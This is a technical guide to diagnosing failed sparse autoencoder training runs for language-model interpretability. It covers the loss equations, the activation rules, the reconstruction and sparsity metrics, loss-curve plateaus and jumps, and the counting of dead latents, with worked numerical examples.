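# Diagnosing failed sparse autoencoder runs from loss curves and latent statistics

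## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and what a run records

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild the internal activations of a larger model from a few active hidden units. An activation here is the vector that one layer of the larger model, usually a language model, produces for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each hidden unit, called a latent, has its own direction in that vector space, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Training takes fairly little compute. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens software library, a decent SAE can be trained in a matter of hours on a single GPU. But a failed run is easy to miss, because the loss can be low even when most latents never fire, or when the latents correspond to nothing in the model. Practitioners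 therefore have to check the other numbers logged during the run.

### Why there are more latents than dimensions

Individual neurons make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this with superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A feature here is a concept or direction that the studied model represents. Superposition works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input, because otherwise the network could not distinguish which combination had produced a given activation.

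If the hypothesis holds, one direction per dimension is too few, so the SAE's dictionary (its set of directions) needs more directions than the space has dimensions. Many different mixtures of latents can then reproduce the same vector, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them down.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary fired on Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. The team found one neuron with Arabic among its top twenty examples, and just one of those twenty was Arabic.

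*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for what the model is supposed to contain, though the literature often uses "feature" for both. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a run can produce many latents, few of which correspond to features.

### The equations

Take an activation vector x with d entries and an SAE with m latents, where m is usually much larger than d. The encoder turns x into m latent values, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximation x̂:

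f(x) = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are bias vectors, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets most latents to zero. The value of a latent before σ is its pre-activation. Column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction when it fires, in proportion to its value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the training loss in a general form that covers the common variants:

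loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f) + α L_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S penalises the use of many latents, and the sparsity coefficient λ sets its weight. L_aux is an optional term, used in some recipes to revive latents that have stopped firing. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of activations, and the optimiser (nearly always Adam, a form of gradient descent) adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Bricken and colleagues ran a million steps with 8,192 vectors in each.

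Values of λ are not directly comparable between runs if some code sums the squared error over the d entries of the vector and other code averages it. Bricken and colleagues average the error but sum the penalty, so the same λ gives the penalty d times more weight relative to the reconstruction term than it would in code that sums both.

### How the SAE stays sparse

The oldest recipe uses ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero, together with an L1 penalty, S = ‖f‖₁, the sum of the latent values. L1 stands in for the number of active latents, which gives no usable gradient. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two side effects. L1 penalizes the size of a latent's value as well as its being active, so it shrinks the values and makes the reconstruction too small. The penalty can also be lowered by halving the encoder weights and doubling the decoder weights,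 which changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents. The usual way to prevent this rescaling is to hold every decoder column at unit length.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch. It keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. In the paper's experiments, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, the paper replaces this rule with one fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values the rule kept, so that an input's latents don't depend on the rest of its batch.

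JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold θ. Pre-activations above θ pass through unchanged, and those below become zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly. This number changes in jumps, so its true gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. They replace that gradient with an estimate computed from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold.

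| Rule | What stays above zero | Sparsity term | What sets the number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | every positive pre-activation | λ‖f‖₁ | λ, indirectly |
| TopK | the k largest on each input | none | k, on every input |
| BatchTopK | the n × k largest in a batch of n | none | k, on average over the batch |
| JumpReLU | values above a learned threshold | λ‖f‖₀ | λ, indirectly |

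The last row has an exception. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a penalty on the squared distance between the count and a chosen target, and McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a version of it. With this penalty, λ controls how strongly training holds the count near the target.

The activation rule determines which logged numbers are useful. In a TopK run, the number of active latents stays at k from the first step, so it can't show whether the run is healthy. In a ReLU or ordinary JumpReLU run, training determines this number, and it is one of the first things to check. Decode Research now recommends BatchTopK and JumpReLU and labels ReLU and TopK as legacy architectures, but many published SAEs and most of the early advice on diagnosing runs come from ReLU runs.

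### The logged quantities

**Mean squared error (MSE)** is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over inputs. It depends on the scale of the data, so an MSE of 40 can't be interpreted without knowing that scale. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out that MSE varies a great deal between layers and models, since later layers tend to have larger activations.

**Normalised MSE**, as Gao and colleagues define it, is the MSE divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the mean. Other papers call this the fraction of variance unexplained.

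**Explained variance** is usually 1 minus the normalised MSE, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error x − x̂ instead of its mean square. A constant offset in the reconstruction lowers only the first version.

**L0** is the average number of latents active per input.

**Cross-entropy loss recovered** measures whether the reconstruction preserves what the model needs. Researchers run the language model three times: as it is, with its activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions, and with them replaced by zeros. Writing H for the model's average next-token prediction loss (its cross-entropy), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the score as

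(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

An SAE that reproduces every activation scores 1, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0.

A latent's **firing frequency** is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. Practitioners plot the frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary as a histogram with a logarithmic frequency axis, because the frequencies span many orders of magnitude. One of Bricken and colleagues' histograms had a peak near one token in ten million and another near one in a hundred thousand, and a linear axis would have put both in a single bar at zero. Latents that never fired must be counted separately, because zero has no logarithm. Latents active on more than about 10% of inputs are called dense latents.

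An invented batch shows how the numbers are related. The activations have two entries, and the SAE has four latents and biases of zero. Latent 1 points along (1, 0) and latent 2 along (0, 1). Latents 3 and 4 do not fire.

| Input x | Latent values | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 3, 0, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 0, 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| (2, 4) | 2, 3, 0, 0 | (2, 3) | 1 |

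- The MSE is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67, or 0.33 in code that averages over the two entries.
- The mean input is (2, 2), and the inputs lie at squared distances 8, 4 and 4 from it, an average of 5.33. Normalised MSE is 0.67 / 5.33 = 0.125.
- Explained variance is 0.875 by the usual formula. By the other it is 0.917, because the reconstructions fall short by a third of a unit on average in each entry and that formula does not count a steady shortfall.
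- L0 is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.33.
- Suppose the language model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with the reconstructions and 7.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is (3.4 − 7.0) / (3.0 − 7.0) = 0.90.

The firing frequencies are 2/3, 2/3, 0 and 0, which add up to L0, as firing frequencies always do. Two of the four latents never fired, and none of the five figures in the list shows this.

Two of these scores make an SAE look better than it is. One is loss recovered, which depends heavily on its baseline, the model's loss with the activations knocked out. If that loss had been 5.0 instead of 7.0 in the toy model, the same SAE would have scored 0.80. Zeroing a real model's activations raises its loss so much that almost any SAE scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 that scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well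 as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The score also levels off early in training. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it was 0.980 after 5 million training tokens and 0.990 after 500 million.

Explained variance has a different weakness, because a few very large activation values can dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models a single direction carries nearly all of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores very high even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total. Their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance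 but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

### Three senses of failure

People who say that an SAE run failed may mean quite different things, and the evidence for each sits in a different place.

The simplest case is an optimisation failure, in which the loss diverges or training stalls far from a usable solution. Bricken and colleagues found that giving dead latents new weights too often could make training diverge. A stall can be harder to notice. Decode Research warns that L0 in some JumpReLU runs may not have come down by the end of training, and advises widening the window around the threshold. This makes sense because a threshold gets no gradient when no pre-activations land near it. Optimisation failures show up in the step-by-step curves. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a collapse in reconstruction on one layer of SmolLM3-3B and traces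 it to unstable threshold learning, using the saved histories of every run and twelve new full-length runs.

A run can also converge smoothly and leave much of the dictionary unused. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs on image-generating models, reports a TopK SAE that had an explained variance of 0.9997 but used only 1.5% of its dictionary. Subtracting the mean from the inputs raised the used share to 7.4%, while the explained variance stayed the same to four decimal places. Only the firing frequencies distinguish the two runs. The two kinds of failure can also be connected. The SmolLM3 collapse began in the dead latents, and periodically resetting the thresholds of revived latents suppressed it.

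The hardest failure to detect is a good reconstruction built from latents that do not match the model's features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. A milder version of this failure appeared when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known feature directions. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of the dictionary, recovered the true features best but had poor explained variance. Choosing between the two by reconstruction would therefore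 have favored the one that recovered the true features less well. On a real language model the true features are unknown, so no logged quantity can test for this failure directly.

### The search for a single number

In most of machine learning, researchers can judge whether a method works by its held-out test loss. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for an equivalent for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory. Their main candidate, taken from information theory, was to prefer the dictionary that minimises the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together. This measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were, and runs with hundreds of active latents per input and low error could score better than sparser ones. The team instead relied on a combination of manual inspection of latents, firing frequencies, reconstruction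 loss, and toy models where they knew the right answer.

Later work has added many measurements without replacing that approach. Karvonen and colleagues built a suite of eight evaluations on the stated premise that no single metric is ideal, and they regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited most of that suite and found that two of its metrics could get worse during training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. In a test of four close variants of one architecture, each trained with three seeds, only seven of 34 measurements distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven were reconstruction metrics. MSE separated the runs more cleanly than any measure of latent quality did, even though good reconstruction guarantees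 little about the latents.

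## Reading the loss curve: plateaus, rises and jumps

The loss of a healthy SAE run falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The loss of a stuck run also flattens, so diagnosing a plateau requires checking the loss level where the curve flattens and the other metrics logged at that point.

In ordinary flattening, the loss keeps falling, but each further million tokens lowers it by less than the million before. Eventually the run approaches its error floor, the lowest loss that a dictionary of its size can reach with a given number of active latents. An early plateau is a flat stretch far above that floor that starts before the SAE has learned much. Only the early plateau is a fault, and you need a rough idea of where the floor is to recognise one.

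### Reference levels

A normalised MSE of 1 is the error of always predicting the mean activation, whatever the model or SAE. An SAE ends up at this value when none of its latents fire, because it then outputs only its decoder bias, and the best constant output is the mean. The error can be higher at the start of training, since random weights may reconstruct worse than the mean does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, reports that the initial reconstruction loss grows with the number of latents. Late in a run, a value above 1 is a serious sign, because the latents are adding more error than they remove.

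There is no such constant for the loss a good run should end at. The table below gives final values from Anthropic's SAEs on small transformers and from the SAEs trained on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026). The MLP is the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, and the residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. For the Llama rows, normalised MSE is 1 minus the explained variance reported in the paper.

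| Activations | Latents | L0 | Normalised MSE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, MLP | 131,072 | 39 | 0.07 | Anthropic |
| Four-layer transformer, MLP | 131,072 | 70 | 0.13 | Anthropic |
| Four-layer transformer, residual stream | 131,072 | 82 | 0.10 | Anthropic |
| Four-layer transformer, residual stream | 131,072 | 33 | 0.16 | Anthropic |
| Four-layer transformer, residual stream | 131,072 | 9 | 0.25 | Anthropic |
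| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 16k | 32 | 0.35 | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual stream | 128k | 32 | 0.28 | Koriagin and colleagues |

The three residual-stream runs on the four-layer transformer differ only in λ, yet their errors range from 0.10 to 0.25. An error of 0.25 is therefore normal at an L0 of 9 but would be poor at an L0 of 82. With about the same L0 and dictionary size, the error on Llama is nearly twice that on the small transformer. The layer also makes some difference. With 32k latents and 32 of them active, Koriagin and colleagues explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 5 of Llama and 68.1% at layer 15. The best reference for a new run is an earlier good run on the same layer, with similar L0 and the same input normalisation.

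### The loss to expect at a given size

Where no earlier run exists, scaling laws give a rough substitute. These are formulas, fitted to many runs, that relate the loss to dictionary size and amount of training. Anthropic varied the number of latents and training steps on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, holding λ at 5, and looked for the lowest total loss at each compute budget, with compute proportional to latents times steps. The team found total loss a useful proxy for dictionary quality but warned that the link is imperfect and may not hold at sufficient scale. SAEs with similar losses can also differ. In some of the team's runs, doubling the training and halving the number of latents changed the MSE and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

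Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations until the loss stopped improving. For n latents with k active, they fitted the normalised MSE as

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on n, so it sets a minimum loss for every dictionary size. With 32 active latents, the formula gives 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for 16.8 million. A run with 131,072 latents that levelled off at 0.45 would therefore be close to the predicted 0.42, even though 0.45 looks bad beside the values in the table.

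The constant term puzzled the team, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything. They guess that part of every activation is close to unstructured noise, which an SAE can only learn extremely slowly. To test this, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. Doubling the number of latents lowered the error by about 3%, compared with about 16% on real GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. Over the range of practical SAE sizes, error that shrinks so slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant.

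Wider dictionaries also take longer to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents need about four times as many tokens. A wide SAE trained on only as many tokens as a narrow one needs will end with its loss still falling. In the Llama runs, for example, doubling the training tokens from 640 million to 1.28 billion raised the explained variance of the 128k dictionary from 0.711 to 0.720, while the 16k dictionary gained less than 0.001.

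The newest of these laws, from November 2026, separates the amount of training from the variety of the data. Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on stored activations, replaying small stores up to 128 times and using large ones only once. They fitted the explained variance as

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N^(−0.477)

The paper doesn't state the units, but its measurements fit if D is in thousands of latents and N in millions of activations. For 32k latents and 1.28 billion fresh activations, the formula gives 0.760 − 0.061 − 0.015 ≈ 0.685, and the measured value was 0.681. N counts repeated activations for less than fresh ones. According to the fit, 10 million activations replayed 128 times count as about 177 million fresh ones for a 32k dictionary, which raises the last term from 0.015 to 0.037. Each configuration ran only once, and all 96 runs used 32 active latents (an L0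 of 32). A JumpReLU SAE with the same 32k latents but an L0 near 100 explained 76% of the variance instead of 68%, so the formula can't give the floor for a run with a different sparsity.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer an explanation of why the loss follows a power law. They assume that each feature needs one latent and that the SAE learns the most common features first. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), the features that an SAE with N latents hasn't learned contribute a loss proportional to N^−α.

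But a second mechanism produces the same kind of curve. Some features may vary continuously in several dimensions, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more latents. Suppose the loss on such a feature, called a feature manifold, falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is smaller than α, common manifolds take up most of the dictionary and the SAE fails to learn rarer features. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

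Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Their best evidence against it comes from manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the origin, as real activations seem to. On these manifolds, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension.

### Early plateaus and what causes them

When the curve goes flat near a normalised MSE of 1, the first number to check is L0. If it has dropped to zero, the penalty was strong enough to switch off every latent. A ReLU passes no gradient to a latent that doesn't fire, so the reconstruction term can't reactivate them, and only the decoder bias continues to train. This can't happen in a TopK run, which always keeps k latents active.

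If L0 is above zero, the next check is how many latents have fired since step 0. Latents that never fired point to a problem with the initialisation or the input data, such as a large offset in the mean activation. The few working latents then do all the reconstruction, and the loss settles roughly where it would with a much smaller dictionary. A high count of silent latents early in the run is not enough to diagnose this, because in several setups that Gao and colleagues tested, the number of dead latents spiked early and then fell for the rest of training.

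*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example of a run stuck with few working latents. The paper's SAE uses one computation to decide which latents fire and another to set their values, and an auxiliary loss trains the first. Without that loss, on the MLP output of Pythia-1B, L0 stayed between 1.7 and 2.2 at every value of λ in the sweep. About 98% of the latents were dead, and the SAE explained 35% of the variance, compared with 74% for the full version. You can recognize this failure by an L0 that doesn't respond to λ, because in a working SAE of this type a weaker penalty lets more latents fire.

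If the learning rate is too small, the loss falls very slowly through the whole run, while L0 and the dead count may look ordinary. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, and a typical entry of a unit-length decoder vector in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. At a learning rate of 0.00005, Anthropic's suggested default, an entry can change by its own size in around 300 steps. At 0.000001, the same change takes about 16,000 steps. A short run with a larger learning rate tests for this problem, since the loss should fall much faster if the original rate was too small.

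Too little variety in the training data causes a milder plateau, which more training on the same data cannot fix. In the 128-million-token runs of Koriagin and colleagues, the 16k dictionary explained 58% of the variance of held-out activations when trained repeatedly on the same 1 million activations, and 64% when every activation was new. To identify this cause, one can continue training on fresh activations and check whether the held-out error drops.

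An SAE might also get stuck with sensible settings because of the shape of the loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) proves that an approximation to the SAE loss is piecewise biconvex. This means that, while the set of features activating each latent stays fixed, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held constant, so any local minimum is also a global one. But the loss need not be convex in both together. Training can therefore reach a partial minimum, where changing either part alone brings no improvement although a much better solution exists. The proof leaves out bias terms and assumes features are so rare that two almost never occur together.

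The paper gives a small example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents that keeps only the larger one:

- Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1), so it fires with value 1 on both features. Its decoder vector is (½, ½).
- Latent 2 has weights of zero and never fires.
- The reconstruction is (½, ½) for both features. The squared error is ½ on each, and the loss, which adds the two, is 1.

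Neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. Given the encoder, the best decoder vector is (½, ½), a compromise between the two features, and given that vector, the best latent value is 1 on both. Giving each feature its own latent would bring the loss to zero. If the two features are equally common, (½, ½) is also the mean input, so this SAE has a normalised MSE of exactly 1 despite an L0 of 1. No single latent can get the loss below 1 on these two features, so reducing it requires reviving latent 2 rather than retraining latent 1.

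Tang and colleagues also prove that there are many such points. Any division of the features among the latents has a partial minimum with a loss above zero if some encoder can produce that division and at least one latent responds to several features. The proof doesn't establish how often real training gets stuck in one, because gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, which may still lower the loss from a partial minimum.

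The paper's test on a real model used an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 30,000 steps. The run that gave dead latents new weights after 5,000 steps ended with a lower loss than the run that didn't. That fits the theory, but reviving dead latents should lower the loss anyway, because more latents can then contribute to the reconstruction.

### Why the loss of a healthy run can rise

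Many recipes start with λ at zero and raise it gradually, a practice called penalty warm-up. Anthropic raises it over the first 5% of steps, which is 10,000 steps in a run of 200,000. During this period the total loss can climb even though nothing is wrong, because the formula for the loss is itself changing. An invented run shows how:

| Point in warm-up | λ | MSE | Penalty before weighting | Total loss | Total at the final λ |
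|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.04 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Halfway | 0.0025 | 0.08 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Halfway through, for example, the total is 0.08 + 0.0025 × 24 = 0.14. This run looks terrible on the usual plot because the MSE triples and the total rises from 0.04 to 0.18. The last column recalculates the loss at all three points using the final λ of 0.005, and that loss falls throughout. The SAE is becoming much sparser and somewhat less accurate, which is the tradeoff the penalty is meant to produce.

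The rise would occur even with a perfect optimiser. Let M be the MSE, P the penalty, and L*(λ) the lowest possible value of M + λP. At a smaller λ₁, the weights that are best at a larger λ₂ give a total loss of M + λ₁P, which is no more than M + λ₂P because P is never negative. So L*(λ₁) can't exceed L*(λ₂), and the lowest possible total can only stay level or rise as λ grows. In practice, fast learning early in the run may offset this increase, and the curve may only flatten.

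Anthropic notes that losses from runs with different L1 coefficients are not comparable. The same is true of two steps in one run while the coefficient λ is warming up. Logging the MSE and the unweighted penalty separately avoids the confusion, as does recomputing the total loss at the final λ. If the total keeps rising after λ has stopped changing, the rise needs another explanation. An L0 falling toward zero is a bad sign even during warm-up.

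TopK runs have no sparsity penalty, but their MSE can also rise if the number of active latents is reduced during training. Koriagin and colleagues start their TopK-type runs with 128 active latents and reduce the number to 32 over the first 10% of training. By Gao and colleagues' formula, that change alone raises the MSE floor for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents from 0.34 to 0.42 on GPT-4 activations.

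### Jumps after resampling

Some recipes give dead latents new weights at set points in training, which is called resampling. The loss typically leaps at that step and then recovers. To see why, take an input x and let r be the part of it that the SAE currently misses, x − x̂. If a new latent fires with value a along a unit-length direction v, the squared error becomes

‖r − av‖² = ‖r‖² − 2a(r · v) + a²

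The new latent lowers the error only if a is less than 2(r · v). Resampling usually points the new latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and on those inputs r · v is large. But the new latents also fire on other inputs, where r · v is close to zero and each latent adds about a² to the error. If thousands of latents start firing at the same step, the total increase is large. L0 also rises, as does the L1 penalty in runs that have one.

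Training then reduces the latents' activity on the inputs where they do harm. The loss falls again and should settle below its old level, because the SAE now has more working latents. L0 may end up slightly higher. The jump is harmless if it occurs at a scheduled resampling step and the loss recovers well before the next one. If each recovery ends at a higher loss than the last, resampling is damaging the run.

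A jump at any other step may come from something else that changed there, such as the learning rate, λ, or the set of weights being trained. It may also come from a numerical failure. Gao and colleagues found that their auxiliary loss for dead latents was very occasionally NaN ("not a number") at large scale. They set it to zero when that happened, because a single NaN can spread to every weight and end the run. On GPT-4, they also had to limit the size of the gradients to keep runs with higher learning rates from diverging.

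### A jump without recovery: the SmolLM3-3B collapse

The collapse in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* is unusually well documented because the team kept the loss histories even of abandoned pilot runs. In this paper's SAEs, a latent can take positive or negative values, and it fires only when its pre-activation lies outside a dead zone around zero, bounded by two learned thresholds. On SmolLM3-3B, training kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps and then let them change.

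The design worked on five of the six combinations of model and site. The exception was the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, where SAEs with 32,768 latents were trained at eight values of λ, with three seeds per value. At the two smallest values, all the SAEs explained more than 99% of the variance. At the larger values, the MSE reached 6.0 and the explained variance fell as low as −4.3, which corresponds to a normalised MSE above 5. The reconstructions recovered as little as 17.5% of the language model's loss.

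The final MSE was erratic, and at one value of λ the three seeds ended at 0.23, 1.24 and 0.18. But L0 fell from about 760 to about 30 as λ increased, much as it would in a healthy sweep, so checking only the sparsity would not have revealed the problem.

To find the cause, the team sorted all the runs at this site with a fixed rule that compares each run's later losses with its typical loss in an earlier window. The window ends when the thresholds begin to train or after a tenth of training, whichever is later. A run counts as collapsed if its final explained variance is below 0.5, or if its loss is more than ten times the typical value on over 10% of the steps after the window. It counts as degraded if its loss is more than three times the typical value on over 25% of those steps.

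The main set of runs looked normal for 80,000 steps, until the thresholds began to train. The loss typically shot up eight steps later. This timing suggested that threshold learning was the cause, but the length of the frozen period and the strength of the auxiliary loss could also have contributed. The team therefore trained 12 new SAEs at full length. Nine used the usual auxiliary loss and kept their thresholds frozen for 0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps, and three combined the longest frozen period with a weaker auxiliary loss. All 12 collapsed, and in the six with 80,000 frozen steps, the collapse began within four steps of the thresholds starting to train.

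Good runs differed from bad ones in whether they reset the thresholds of resampled latents. All the runs resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps, but only some also returned the thresholds of those latents to their starting value.

| SAEs at this site | Threshold reset | Collapsed | Degraded | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents, main runs | off | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| 32,768 latents, pilots | off | 35 | 0 | 13 |
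| 32,768 latents, new runs | off | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 latents, pilots | off | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 32,768 latents, pilots | on | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16,384 latents, main runs and pilots | on | 0 | 0 | 56 |

A plausible reason is that, without the reset, a revived latent gets new weights but keeps a threshold that no longer suits them. The experiments do not test this directly.

The evidence that the reset works is strong for the smaller dictionary, where 48 runs with the reset ran to full length and all stayed stable. It is weaker for the larger one. The pilot runs that used the reset with 32,768 latents ended at 200,000 or 225,000 steps, and a quarter of them had degraded by then. All 12 new runs had the reset switched off, so they confirm when the collapse starts but do not test whether the reset works. The team has not yet run an experiment that varies dictionary size, starting threshold and reset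 independently.

They recommend combining the reset with a very small starting threshold, but a threshold that small can leave many latents dead in other setups. In runs without the reset on the MLP output of Pythia-1B, a starting threshold of 0.001 left 27% of latents dead, compared with 0.8% at the usual 0.1.

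## Dead latents and how they are counted

A latent is dead if it has not fired within a stated window of inputs, and the windows in use range from a single batch to about 100 million inputs. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will usually count as dead over a single batch but not over 100 million inputs. A figure such as the 27% of dead latents on Pythia-1B is therefore hard to interpret unless you know the window.

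### The windows in use

A latent is commonly counted as dead if it has not fired in ten million inputs. Anthropic used this threshold in April 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used it a month later in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues adopted it from them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired in 12,500 training steps, which is about 102 million inputs at 8,192 inputs per step. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses 5 million.

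Some papers count optimiser steps instead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) calls a latent dead if it hasn't fired for a set number of steps, and *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tried limits from 256 to 8,192 steps. You need the batch size to compare these limits with the others, since 256 steps cover 2.1 million inputs at a batch size of 8,192 but only 131,072 at a batch size of 512.

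The shortest window for counting dead latents is one batch. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a guide to a simple revival loss, gives code that marks a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in the current batch. The code uses this label only to choose which latents the loss pushes towards firing at that step. Counting the labelled latents would greatly overestimate how much of the dictionary is unused.

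With a small dataset, one can count dead latents over all of it. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings of medical texts, the vectors that a search system uses to match documents to queries. Their auxiliary loss acts on latents that did not fire for a whole epoch (one pass through the training texts), while their published count covers latents that fire on none of the training texts or queries. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a model trained on patients' disease histories, also uses two definitions, one based on a recent stretch of training for the loss and one based on the evaluation set for the published count. The two definitions can give different counts for the same SAE.

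A count made during training also lags, because a latent that stops firing is still counted as live until the window has passed. For a window of 10 million inputs and a batch size of 4,096, that takes about 2,400 steps. The count may also have to start at zero. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no latent can count as dead until the SAE has trained on 10 million activations, so a flat line at zero before then is not evidence of a healthy run.

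When a run repeats data, a window contains fewer distinct inputs than its length suggests. Some runs in the same paper replay 12,288 distinct activations until the SAE has seen 32.8 million in total. A window of 10 million then covers each activation about 800 times, but a latent that fires on none of the 12,288 will look dead however long the window is.

### The chance of calling a live latent dead

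Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of inputs, and each input is an independent draw. It stays silent on one input with probability 1 − p, and on N inputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

P(silent for N inputs) = (1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

The product pN is the number of times the latent is expected to fire in the window. With p = 10⁻⁷ and N = 10 million, pN is 1, and the latent has a 37% chance of being counted as dead. A latent that fires ten times as often, with p = 10⁻⁶, has a pN of 10 and only a 0.0045% chance of being counted as dead, or about 1 in 22,000.

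| Window | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁷ | p = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 4,096 | 66% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 102 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 36% |

The formula can also be used to estimate an upper bound on p for a silent latent. If pN = 3, a latent has only a 5% chance of staying silent over N inputs, so silence is good evidence that p is below about 3/N. For a window of 10 million inputs, that bound is 3 × 10⁻⁷, so a latent that was silent throughout the window may still fire occasionally.

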